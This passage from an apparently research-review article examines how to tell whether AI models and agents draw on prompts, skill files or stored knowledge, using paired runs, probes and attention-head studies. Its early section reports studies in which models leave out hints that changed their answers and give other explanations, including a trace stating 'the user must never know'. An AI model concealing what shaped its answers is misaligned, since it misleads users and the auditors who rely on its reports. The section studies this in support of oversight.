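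The researchers describe these as false accounts of provenance. A statement that a particular teammate supplied a nonexistent file is plainly false, but the measure also counts vaguer replies. In one run with a file, a Qwen2.5-14B team credited the right specialist but named the skills "logical reasoning" and "derivation" instead of Forward Chaining. A team without a file that gave the same names would be counted as inventing a source, although it presumably did use logical reasoning learned in training. A form that let the model mark a skill as supplied, recalled or uncertain would distinguish an invented file from an accurate description of recalled ability.

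### Do models disclose what changed their answers?

A longer-running line of research has asked whether models mention influences on their answers at all. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the basic method of this research to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Young reports that in a later test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

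Young's own tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. An auditor or user who sees only the answers will therefore miss many influences that appear in the traces.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence inside the reasoning trace, where the model could treat it as its own thought. They asked three models for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave that item out. Some of the thoughts gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme reason,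 hatred of humans.

| Model | Item included: no hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint | Disclosed: plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The first three numeric columns show that text in the trace can strongly affect the answer. The last two show how often the model gave the inserted reason when asked why the item was missing. Models often gave a different explanation, such as wanting to cover more fields of science.

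The exact disclosure rates are less certain than the effect on the lists. Hao and colleagues count only explanations that restate the inserted reason and present it as the model's own. They say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the same as the number of runs with a hint. If they asked in every run, some questions were about an item that was on the list, so the model had no omission to explain. In the published case studies, the system prompt also told the model that its thinking was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. This may have encouraged concealment, including in one trace where DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "the user must never know".

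The hint's placement also changed the model's explanation. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put an extreme hint in the user's message instead of the trace. The model again left out the item, but this time its explanation attributed the omission to the user's instruction. Models' explanations may therefore disclose a user's instruction more readily than a reason that appears to be the model's own and reflects badly on it.

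The wording of the question also matters. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models mentioned misleading hints in 20.7% of ordinary runs, but said they had noticed them in 99.4% of cases when asked directly. Mehta interprets the gap as deliberate omission, but concedes that the question itself may have produced the admissions. In one of his controls, models that were told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of runs that contained none. BackTrace's question names a skill and asks the model whether it used it, which may invite agreement in the same way.

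A trace that doesn't mention an influence is also ambiguous evidence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short written explanation must leave out some of what influenced an answer, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. They sampled many traces per question from three small models. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned a professor's suggested answer was close to 0.9. For the other two, it stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. These results show that an omission in one trace is weak evidence about what the model tends to report. They don't make any single trace more dependable, because repeated sampling will eventually turn up even a rare mention.

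These studies mostly find that models credit too little of the information they use, while BackroomBench mostly finds that they credit too much. The type of information seems to explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues asked models to finish with a line naming any information their answer relied on. In their main test set, Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. It credited tool outputs in 94% of cases where they had changed the answer, but also in 49% of cases where they hadn't. Models may credit skill files much as they credit tool outputs, since the developer supplies skill files for the model to use.

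The problem persists in newer models. Eleven leading models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol credited 17%.

Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses, corrected only the final line to match the repeated removal tests, and fine-tuned the models on the result. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on users' suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When its answer agreed with the suggestion, and it had to distinguish answers it would have given anyway from answers it took from the suggestion, the figure rose from 0.49 to 0.77. They tested short answers rather than procedures, and their labels, like BackTrace, count information that reinforces an answer without changing it as having no influence. When a model trained this way writes that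 it relied on nothing, it is predicting that its answer would stay the same if the supplied text were removed, and it may still have read and followed that text.

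## Software agents run with and without a skill file

With software agents, researchers can compare a model's steps, not just its final answers as in BackroomBench. A software agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. Its log lists these actions in order, along with the reasoning the model wrote between them. If the same agent attempts a task twice, once with a skill file and once without, a researcher can look for steps that appear in only one of the logs.

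### How a skill file reaches the prompt

A skill file, often called SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description of when to use the skill, and a body that sets out the procedure and may include sample code, warnings and checks. In the agents that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Skill or Skip?*, the prompt at first contains only the names and descriptions, and a skill's body is added when the model requests that skill. For example, the description of one skill for a simulated household tells the agent to use it when a task requires a heated object. The body gives instructions for checking that the object and a microwave are available, and then for heating the object.

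An agent can therefore have access to a skill without reading the procedure. The description alone might lead the model to recall a procedure it already knows, just as naming the digit test can. So the comparison run has to leave out both the description and the body, and keep everything else the same. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a testing system that withholds only the skill under test, so the difference between the runs reflects that one file rather than the whole library.

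### Comparing two logs

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of logs from programming tasks. They used SWE-Skills-Bench, a public benchmark in which each task comes with a skill file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 49 tasks, once with the file and once without it. A program then processed each pair of logs in four stages:

1. It converts each log into a sequence of events of five types: reading, writing, running a command, searching and thinking.
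2. It divides the sequence into phases. Orientation lasts until the agent first writes to a file, implementation covers the edits, and validation covers the tests. Edits after a failed test count as debugging, and whatever follows a successful test counts as finalization.
3. It matches phases of the same type across the two logs, allowing for different lengths. Within matched phases, it pairs passages of reasoning that have similar wording and compares the actions after each one. It records a difference if the agent worked on a different file, wrote different content, got a different result, or acted in only one run.
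4. It applies fixed rules to each difference to decide which of five patterns it fits. A difference can fit several patterns or none.

Matching by reasoning can miss an action that has no counterpart in the other log, so the program also searches for files that the agent wrote to only when it had the skill. This search found 112 of the 696 differences in the study.

### Patterns that refer to stored knowledge

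Two of the five patterns depend on what the model already knows. In procedural scaffolding, the skill file supplies a sequence of steps missing from the model's knowledge. A run counts as procedural scaffolding if the agent's work follows the order of a section of the file, the agent cites the file's steps at key points, and the run without the file lacks the corresponding step.

In redundant exploration, the file repeats what the agent already knows, or leads it through extra rounds of editing and testing that produce much the same code. Under the rule, the two runs should have similar reasoning, similar final code and the same outcome, but the run with the file should have more actions and many more tokens.

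If these labels were reliable, they would help show where a skill came from. Procedural scaffolding would mark skills that only the prompt supplied, and redundant exploration would mark skills that were also in the weights.

The other three patterns are ways the agent uses the file. In edge-case prompting, it adds a safeguard listed in the file. In concept bleed, it produces material that the file discusses but that wasn't part of the task. In surface anchoring, it copies a phrase from the file into a project where the phrase doesn't fit.

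In one shell-scripting task, the agent copied a line from the skill file into its scripts. The line, `set -Eeuo pipefail`, makes a script stop when a command fails or a variable is undefined, and the file recommends starting every script with it. Without the file, the agent wrote shorter scripts with fewer safeguards. Its code passed 91% of the tests with the file and 73% without it.

The copied line is good evidence that the file affected the agent's wording, because it matches the file and is missing from the run without the file. It is weak evidence that the file taught the model the practice, since shell programmers commonly use a line like this and the model could probably have written one if asked for a cautious script.

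The same task raises a doubt about the rules. It received ten labels for surface anchoring. Zhou and colleagues class surface anchoring as harmful, but they also say that some of the copied text was correct and helped the agent. They haven't checked the labels against human judgments.

### Many differences, little change in test results

The skill files raised the pass rate, the share of a task's tests that the final code passes, by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. The rate stayed the same in 45 of the 49 tasks. Yet the program assigned 522 pattern labels to the differences between the runs.

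| Pass rate without the file | Tasks | Change in pass rate (points) | Tokens with the file, relative to without | All labels per task | Procedural scaffolding per task | Redundant exploration per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 37 | −0.5 | 1.64× | 11.2 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 50% to 90% | 10 | +3.6 | 2.77× | 9.2 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Below 50% | 2 | 0.0 | 2.60× | 7.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks | 49 | +0.3 | 1.91× | 10.7 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

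Zhou and colleagues conclude that the pass rate doesn't measure most of what skills do. Tasks that agents passed at least 90% of the time without the skill file account for 415 of the labels, and the pass rate on those tasks can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

The two patterns that concern stored knowledge, procedural scaffolding and redundant exploration, make up about a tenth of the labels. The averages imply 11 and 42 labels for them, respectively, compared with about 185 each for edge-case prompting and surface anchoring. All 11 scaffolding labels come from tasks in the top row, where the agent passed nearly all the tests without the steps it supposedly failed to recall.

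Some of the labels for redundant exploration are also doubtful. Six of them come from a task on GitLab, a platform for managing code, where the pass rate was 64% without the skill file and 79% with it, so the file wasn't redundant in any ordinary sense.

The GitLab task also distorts the token figures, because the agent used 22 times as many tokens on it with the file as without it. On the other nine tasks in the middle row, the agent used about 0.6 times as many on average, and the median ratio for all 49 tasks was 1.09. In two tasks, the run with the file used 1% to 2% as many tokens as the run without it. A short document is unlikely to have caused such a large reduction, so individual runs may vary widely, or some logs may be incomplete.

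### Two runs can differ by chance

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge. In a long task, one early choice, such as which file to open first, affects everything the model reads afterwards.

If an agent runs a certain check in half of its attempts, whether or not it has the skill file, then in a quarter of paired runs (one with the file, one without) the check will appear only in the run with the file. If a task has a dozen optional steps like this, an auditor comparing one pair will find an average of three that the file seems to have supplied, even though it had no effect.

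Zhou and colleagues had planned three runs per condition on 17 tasks but used their budget for single runs on all 49. They acknowledge they can't estimate how much runs of the same task vary, and they call the comparison descriptive, not causal. The lack of repeat runs matters most when explaining results on individual tasks. The pass rate fell on only one task, from 100% to 80%, and they suggest the agent stopped early because the file's procedure ended with committing and documenting the work. That is plausible, but the agent might also stop early in some runs without the file.

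The obvious control is to run the agent several times without the skill file and compare those runs with each other. Their prompts are identical, so any differences between them are noise. The effect of the file is then the excess over that noise:

excess = difference(with file, without file) − difference(without file, without file)

The pattern labels need the same check. A researcher could take two runs without the file, treat one as if it had the file, and apply the rules. Any text labeled this way as scaffolding or copying would be a false positive.

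Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Artifact-to-Capability*, using the board game Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for a move in each of 1,756 positions, with and without written lessons that it had drawn from earlier games.

| Comparison | Positions where the moves differed |
|---|---|
| Two runs without lessons | 46.7% |
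| One run with lessons and one without, for six sets of lessons | 59.8% to 78.2% |

Chance differences were 60% to 78% as common as the differences seen with lessons, even though the researchers kept the randomness setting low. Each choice also started from a fixed position, so chance differences couldn't build up as they can over a long programming task. Without the control, all the differences in the second row would seem to be effects of the lessons.

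The lessons helped the model follow the rules but didn't help it choose better moves. The share of all moves that met the tactical goal for the position rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%, because the model made fewer illegal moves, such as playing on an occupied point. Among legal moves, the share that met the goal fell from 16.0% to between 11.6% and 14.5%.

Subtracting the noise gives a better estimate of the skill file's total effect, but it doesn't show which steps changed because of the file. To link a step to the file, an auditor needs repeated runs with and without it. If a step appears in nine of ten runs with the file and two of ten without it, the file almost certainly makes the step more likely.

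### A missing step may still be within the agent's ability

Those two runs without the file would also show that the agent can take the step unaided. Procedural scaffolding would then be the wrong description, because the model's knowledge includes the step and the file only makes the agent take it more often. Even if the step never appeared in ten runs without the file, the agent might take it when a prompt merely named it. The definition of procedural scaffolding treats a step the agent left out of one run as missing from its knowledge.

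Overdetermination and preemption are also problems for redundant exploration, because an agent that can manage without the skill file may still have followed it. At best, a scaffolding label shows that the agent relied on the file, and a redundancy label shows that the agent could do without the file.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a third condition. The agents worked with no past experience, with cleaned-up logs of earlier runs, or with a skill file that a model had distilled from the same logs. Across 528 matched sets of runs, the agents succeeded 59.1% of the time without past experience, 55.9% with the logs and 61.9% with the skill file.

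Agents given the skill file scored 6.06 points higher than agents given the logs, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 11.36. The file and the logs came from the same past runs, so the advantage probably reflects how the material in the file was selected and organised, not access to more experience. The file's advantage over no past experience was smaller, at 2.8 points.

A language model also judged how the skill file had helped in each set. It chose "procedural anchoring" (a usable order of work or checklist) in 65.7% of cases and "knowledge injection" (facts the agent otherwise lacked) in only 4.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills mostly stabilise an agent's actions and seldom supply missing facts.

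This fits the idea that skill files often organise abilities already in the weights, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. A procedure can be new to a model without containing any new facts, so the label "procedural anchoring" could cover both supplied and recalled skills. The judge also had only one run without the file from which to tell what the agent lacked. The researchers had people check their categories of agent behaviour, but not these labels.

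### Comparing the same tasks

A developer might try to avoid paired runs by giving an agent a skill library and comparing the tasks where it retrieved a skill with those where it didn't. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, show how misleading this can be. On a sample of problems from MATH-500, Llama 3.3-70B did 14.2 points better on problems where it had retrieved a skill. But when they ran the model on those same problems without the library, it did much better than it had with the retrieved skills. Their measure is:

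effect = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ tasks where the agent retrieved a skill

For Llama 3.3-70B, the result was −39.4 points. The first comparison had the opposite sign because the model's choices split the problems into groups that differed in difficulty.

Even a comparison on the same tasks doesn't isolate the effect of a skill's content. Cho and Park took two models that did worse on programming problems after retrieving skills and replaced the retrieved text with other material.

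| Text that the search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 (points) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Deliberately corrupted skills | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

Every kind of retrieved text was associated with worse performance, and the normal skills did no better than irrelevant or corrupted ones. Much of the harm must therefore come from searching or from having extra text in the prompt, rather than from following bad advice. GPT-5.5 reviewed 85 cases in which a correct answer became wrong, and most often found no clear sign that the agent had used the retrieved text. Cho and Park caution that their measure isn't an unbiased causal effect, because the agent selects the tasks by deciding when to search.

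### Hiding skills at random

An agent may have dozens of skills in its prompt at once, too many to test every combination. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, used random subsets, much as ContextCite does for passages. They call the method ASSAY. In one experiment, GPT-5.1 had a library of 103 short skills for working with simulated apps such as email and shopping. The researchers drew 12 random subsets, keeping each skill with probability 0.4, and ran the agent on 15 tasks with each subset. The score of skill j on task i is:

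score(j, i) = success rate on task i when j is present − success rate on task i when j is absent

The paper's most prominent finding is that, for over 90% of the skills, the score varied by more than 0.40 between tasks. The paper presents this as evidence that most skills help on some tasks and hurt on others. But each score rests on about five runs with the skill and seven without it, so its standard deviation can be as high as 0.29. At that level, the highest and lowest of 15 scores would typically differ by about 1.0 even if the skill had no effect. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence that skills' effects vary, since noise alone would pass the 0.40 threshold almost every time, as the appendix confirms.

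The results on new tasks are more convincing. Wang and colleagues used the scores to predict which skills would hurt performance on each new task, then hid those skills. This raised the success rate by 7.5 points on 168 tasks. Hiding the skills with the most positive scores instead lowered performance by 4.7 points. The scores therefore seem somewhat useful for predicting which skills help, even though most individual scores are unreliable.

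On a customer-service benchmark, the full method did not improve GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 gained 7 points, even though its starting score of 73.9% was higher than either model's. These results don't fit well with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that skills in the prompt add less as models become more capable. That pattern would be expected if stronger models already had the skills in their weights.

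### Restarting from the same point

Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs, one with access to skills and one without, across three benchmarks. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. If skills made no difference on average, improvements would outnumber declines by this much only about 2% of the time, so the net benefit is probably real. But without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of the individual changes were due to chance.

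Small average effects are also easy to miss. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) tested skills that a system had extracted from randomly chosen logs. In the five domains of one benchmark, the interval for every estimated effect included zero.

For training, Chen and colleagues used a more controlled design. They stopped an agent partway through a task and continued from that point twice, once requiring it to call a skill and once requiring it to skip the skill. Both branches shared the same history, so earlier chance differences couldn't affect the comparison. They preferred the branch that succeeded, or the shorter one if both succeeded, and trained the model on these preferences together with comparisons of complete runs.

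On household tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 75.8% to 86.7%, while its skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per task. A larger model, trained the same way on other tasks, was tested on questions about people and things, with Wikipedia lookups as its skills. Its lookup rate fell from 78% to 57% for well-known subjects, but only from 94% to 87% for obscure ones, and its accuracy rose slightly in both groups. The lookups it dropped were mostly for questions it could probably answer without them.

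An auditor could use the same branching method to study a single reasoning step. The auditor would restart the agent many times from just before it opens a skill file, and let it read the file in only some of the branches. Comparing the branches would show how much reading the file changes the chance of that step, and whether the agent ever takes the step without the file. The auditor would also have to remove the skill's description from the branches without the file, since the agent may have read it before the restart.

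## Reading the source from a model's internal activity

An agent that can take a step with or without a skill file may write the same step either way, so comparing runs can't show which source it used. The computation behind the step may still differ, and researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look for that difference. Most of their experiments have used facts rather than skills.

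### Hidden states and probes

A transformer represents each token as a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and revises that list in a series of layers. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the hidden state:

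new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from these hidden states. A linear probe computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight in w, then adds the results and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into p, the probability that the model recalled its answer from training. A total of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a total of −2 gives p = 0.12. Training the probe sets w and b from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

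Probes became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for grammatical categories and sentence length in networks' activity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, because a hidden state may contain information that the later layers never use.

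### AttriWiki: one source at a time

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained probes to distinguish names that a model recalls from names that it reads in the prompt. They built their dataset, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages so that only one source could supply each name. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham that mentions King Henry III, the procedure is:

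1. The model tries to produce the king's name in three ways: by answering a question, by completing a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and by continuing the passage from just before the name appears. One success is enough to count the name as known.
2. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
3. If the model fails all three tests, the name stays in the passage. GPT-4o-mini removes a different name instead, so that signs of editing don't give away the label.
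4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The king of England during the battle was", and the model completes it.

The three models in the study, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had each already learned roughly half of the names. Brink, Boer and Ulmer recorded hidden states at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores across the three models. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each label and averages the two labels' scores, so a perfect score is 1.

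| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted blend of all layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small neural network on a blend of layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

The blended probes learn how much weight to give each layer. At the first generated token, the linear version gave most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 19 of 32 in Mistral and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen. The middle and upper layers therefore seem to hold the clearest signal.

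Some of the signal is also in the text, since classifiers that read only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. Passages about names the models knew used more general vocabulary, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while passages about unknown names more often contained terms such as "born in" and "towns". The probes do much better than these classifiers, so they aren't just picking up differences in subject matter.

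However, searching the prompt for the model's answer would probably do better than the probes. By design, the passage contains the name in one group and lacks it in the other, so this search could recover nearly all the labels. A score of 0.96 on AttriWiki therefore doesn't show that a probe can find anything a text search would miss.

### What else could the probe be detecting?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer also tested the linear probe on two question-answering datasets without retraining it. Its accuracy on both ranged from 0.92 to at least 0.99. Each SQuAD question came with a passage that contained the answer, and they used only questions that the model couldn't answer without it. The WebQuestions questions came without passages, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a passage would score perfectly on both datasets.

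Other tests rule out this explanation and two more. Each middle column of the next table shows the label the probe would give if it detected only the property in that column's heading. In every row, the model can already recall the fact.

| What the prompt contains | A passage is present | The answer's words are present | The fact is in the weights | The prompt supports the answer | Linear probe's result |
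|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | Prompt | Weights | Weights | Weights | "Weights" in 92% of cases |
| The answer's words in an unrelated passage (a decoy) | Prompt | Prompt | Weights | Weights | Accuracy of 0.724 |
| A passage that answers the question | Prompt | Prompt | Weights | Prompt | "Prompt" in 87.1% of cases |
| A false statement about the fact | Prompt | Depends on the answer | Weights | Depends on the answer | Macro-F1 of 0.77–0.81 |

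In the decoy test, which used only Llama 3.1-8B, the correct label is "weights" because the passage doesn't answer the question. The linear probe was right in 72.4% of cases and the small neural network in 54.1%, close to chance, even though the network had scored slightly higher on AttriWiki. The network had apparently learned to look for repeated words. Some of the linear probe's many errors may come from wrong labels, since Brink, Boer and Ulmer didn't check that each decoy passage was irrelevant. Seeing a name in an unrelated passage could also help the model recall it, much as a skill's name can help a model recall a stored procedure.

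In the last row, the model either repeats the false statement or gives the answer it learned in training, so its answer shows which source it followed. In every case the prompt contains a statement and the weights contain the fact, so the probe cannot infer the label from the presence of either one. Its score of 0.77 to 0.81 is therefore good evidence that it detects more than which sources are available. However, the score varied by subject, and for Mistral it was 0.84 on geographical facts but 0.37 on facts about companies and their products.

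The probe may instead detect whether the prompt supports the model's answer, which would also fit all four rows. The model's activity could reflect this support after the model has recalled the answer from its weights, without using the prompt to produce it. Support and use occur together in most of the tests, so a probe trained to detect one would also detect the other. The prompt can support an answer without being used when the model already knows that answer.

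A developer could use these labels to decide which answers to check, whether or not the labels accurately describe how the model reached each answer. When a model knew the answer but was given an unrelated passage, a "prompt" label was associated with an increase in errors of up to about 70%. When the model needed the passage, a "weights" label was associated with an increase of about 30%.

### When both sources suffice

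Brink, Boer and Ulmer conclude from the 87.1% result that models overwhelmingly rely on the prompt when they could answer a question either from the passage or from memory. That is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues found that models tend to defer to text in the prompt. But AttriWiki contains no examples that could be answered either way, and no independent evidence shows which source the model used for any of these questions. The probe also has only two labels, so it must choose one even if the model used both sources.

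There is a mathematical reason for caution as well. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, treat a hidden state as a combination of separate contributions:

h = c × (prompt direction) + m × (memory direction) + everything else

The numbers c and m measure how strongly the prompt and memory, respectively, contribute. A linear probe reduces the hidden state to a single total, and many combinations of c and m give the same total. For example, suppose the total is c − m, and a positive total means "prompt". A strong contribution from the prompt and a moderate one from memory (c = 0.9 and m = 0.4) give 0.5, as does a moderate contribution from the prompt alone (c = 0.5 and m = 0). The probe can't distinguish these two cases, even though only the first involves memory.

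Islam and colleagues measure the contributions of the passage and the model's memory separately. They run the model on the same question and passage with instructions to follow only the passage, only its memory, or both. They then swap parts of the hidden state between runs to search for two directions. Replacing the activity along one should make the model give the passage's answer, and replacing it along the other should make it give the remembered answer. They can then measure the activity along each direction at every token of a written explanation.

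They applied this method to Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Mistral-7B. The explanations showed activity along both directions, with slightly more along the memory direction. Near the final answer, the models' activity aligned more closely with the prompt direction when the two sources conflicted, and with the memory direction when they agreed.

This last finding suggests the opposite of the 87.1% result. The studies used different questions, which may explain the disagreement. In SQuAD, the passage states the answer, whereas the cases in Islam and colleagues' study where the sources agreed came from datasets that require common sense or multi-step reasoning. But the two methods may also measure different things, and neither study has an independent record of which source the model used. Augenstein reports a similar problem within the weights, where methods that trace a prediction to training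 examples identified different knowledge as responsible than methods that trace it to neurons.

Islam and colleagues measure the two contributions separately but report each as a share of their total, such as c/(c + m), ignoring signs. Two equally strong contributions therefore give the same half-and-half split as two equally weak ones. The share shows the balance between the sources but not whether either contribution was large enough to produce the answer.

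A researcher could test the 87.1% result by replacing the name in each passage with a false one and running the model again. If the original labels reflect which source the model used, it should adopt the false name more often on questions labelled "prompt" than on those labelled "weights". Kim, Kim and colleagues report in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that models rely on stored facts they hold with high confidence and follow the prompt on less familiar ones. The comparison would therefore have to match facts by how confidently the model knows them, because otherwise a probe that detected only familiarity would pass the test.

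Until someone does a check like this, an auditor should take a "prompt" label on a known fact to mean that the model's activity resembles its activity in cases where only the prompt contained the answer. The label doesn't establish that the model needed the prompt or that it didn't use its memory.

### Separate heads for prompt and stored knowledge

Another approach is to identify the parts of the network that carry information from each source. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They worked backwards from each answer, dividing credit among the heads that made it more probable. In one set of questions, the model followed a false passage. In the other, it had no passage and answered correctly from memory. They scored each head as follows:

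score(head) = average credit with a false passage − average credit with no passage

They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads.

Disabling these heads confirmed that they affect the answers. In Llama 3.1-8B, disabling 20 heads of the relevant type reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the kind of passage, while disabling random heads made little difference. Heads chosen on one dataset also mattered on another, so they weren't specific to the questions used to find them.

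Disabling parametric heads had little effect on answers from a passage, but disabling in-context heads made the model worse at answering from memory as well as from the passage. This is probably because some in-context heads process the question, which is in the prompt even when the answer isn't. A reasoning step can therefore depend on heads that process the prompt even when the step's content comes from the weights.

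Kahardipraja and colleagues distinguished two kinds of in-context heads: task heads, which respond to what the question asks for, and retrieval heads, which copy text. When the researchers increased the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title placed in an unrelated biography, the models reproduced the title 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% for random heads. The researchers tested parametric heads by taking activity from a prompt about one person and inserting it into a question about another. The answer then included the first person's details 35% to 44% of the time, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads.

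They also trained a linear probe on the retrieval heads' outputs. Given one answer from the passage and one from memory, the probe ranked the pair correctly 94% to 98% of the time. It also located the copied word in the passage with 84% to 97% accuracy. But they trained it on false passages, where the answer alone identifies the source, so these scores don't measure how well it works when the passage and memory agree.

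A head's role can also change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested a 2024 proposal that some heads promote only stored knowledge and others only the context. They asked Gemma-2B about capital cities, first using a prompt with a single false sentence that contradicted the stored answer. They identified the four heads that most favoured memory, meaning that disabling them most increased the probability of the false answer. When they used a longer, coherent false passage instead, two of the four heads had the opposite effect. Disabling one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

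The effects of several heads don't add up, either. With the longer passages, disabling the three most useful components raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. So although some heads matter more for one source on average, an auditor can't label a head once and treat its activity as a reliable sign of that source in every prompt.

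When the sources agree, both may contribute to the same answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, built a probe that can look for any name marked in the input. They report that distinct sets of attention heads move stored and supplied knowledge between tokens. They also report that if the two conflict, traces of both remain across the layers, and if they agree, the information accumulates and the amount determines its influence on the output.

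This is closer to overdetermination than to preemption, because both sources add to the same signal. If the finding applies to the SQuAD questions, the best label for many of them would be "both". A researcher would have to intervene on each contribution separately to confirm that either source alone would have been enough.

### An early circuit study of step-by-step reasoning

The head and probe studies above mostly concern short answers. An older study, *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced the circuits, or groups of components that work together, behind a series of reasoning steps. It tested Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, on logic problems about fictional categories, much like those in BackroomBench. For example, if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus, is Max bright? The prompt included six worked examples. The researchers divided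 each solution into ten parts, which involved choosing the next fact, copying it, or drawing an inference.

To find where the model begins to follow the prompt, the researchers identified the next word that each attention head's output most favoured at each token. They then checked whether the current word followed by that next word appeared in the prompt. A head's context-abidance score is the share of tokens for which it did. The model is very unlikely to have learned pairs of invented words in training, so a high score indicates that the head is using the prompt. Scores were mostly low through layer 16 of 32 and then rose. The heads that wrote the answer also appeared from layer 16 onward.

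Dutta and colleagues conclude that earlier layers rely more on associations from pretraining, and later layers more on the prompt. The evidence for the later layers is stronger. A low score shows only that a head doesn't favour the pairs in the prompt. The conversion into words also uses a step designed for the final layer, so it may be inaccurate for earlier ones.

More importantly, the score measures associations between words, not skills. As in BackroomBench, the words are invented but the rules of inference are ordinary. The model may have learned those rules in pretraining, but the six worked examples also demonstrate them. A head in layer 20 that correctly favours "tumpus" after "lempus" is using a fact from the prompt, but this doesn't show where the model got the rule for combining facts.

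In another experiment in the same study, Dutta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the hidden states of two words whether the prompt linked them, for example by stating that lempuses are tumpuses. Linear classifiers failed, but a small neural network succeeded, even with invented words that weren't in its training set. Its accuracy peaked around layers 10 to 15, at about the same level whether the prompt contained no worked examples or up to four. The model therefore didn't need examples to link related terms, so this part of the procedure must have come from its weights. The experiment doesn't show the same for the complete chain of inferences.

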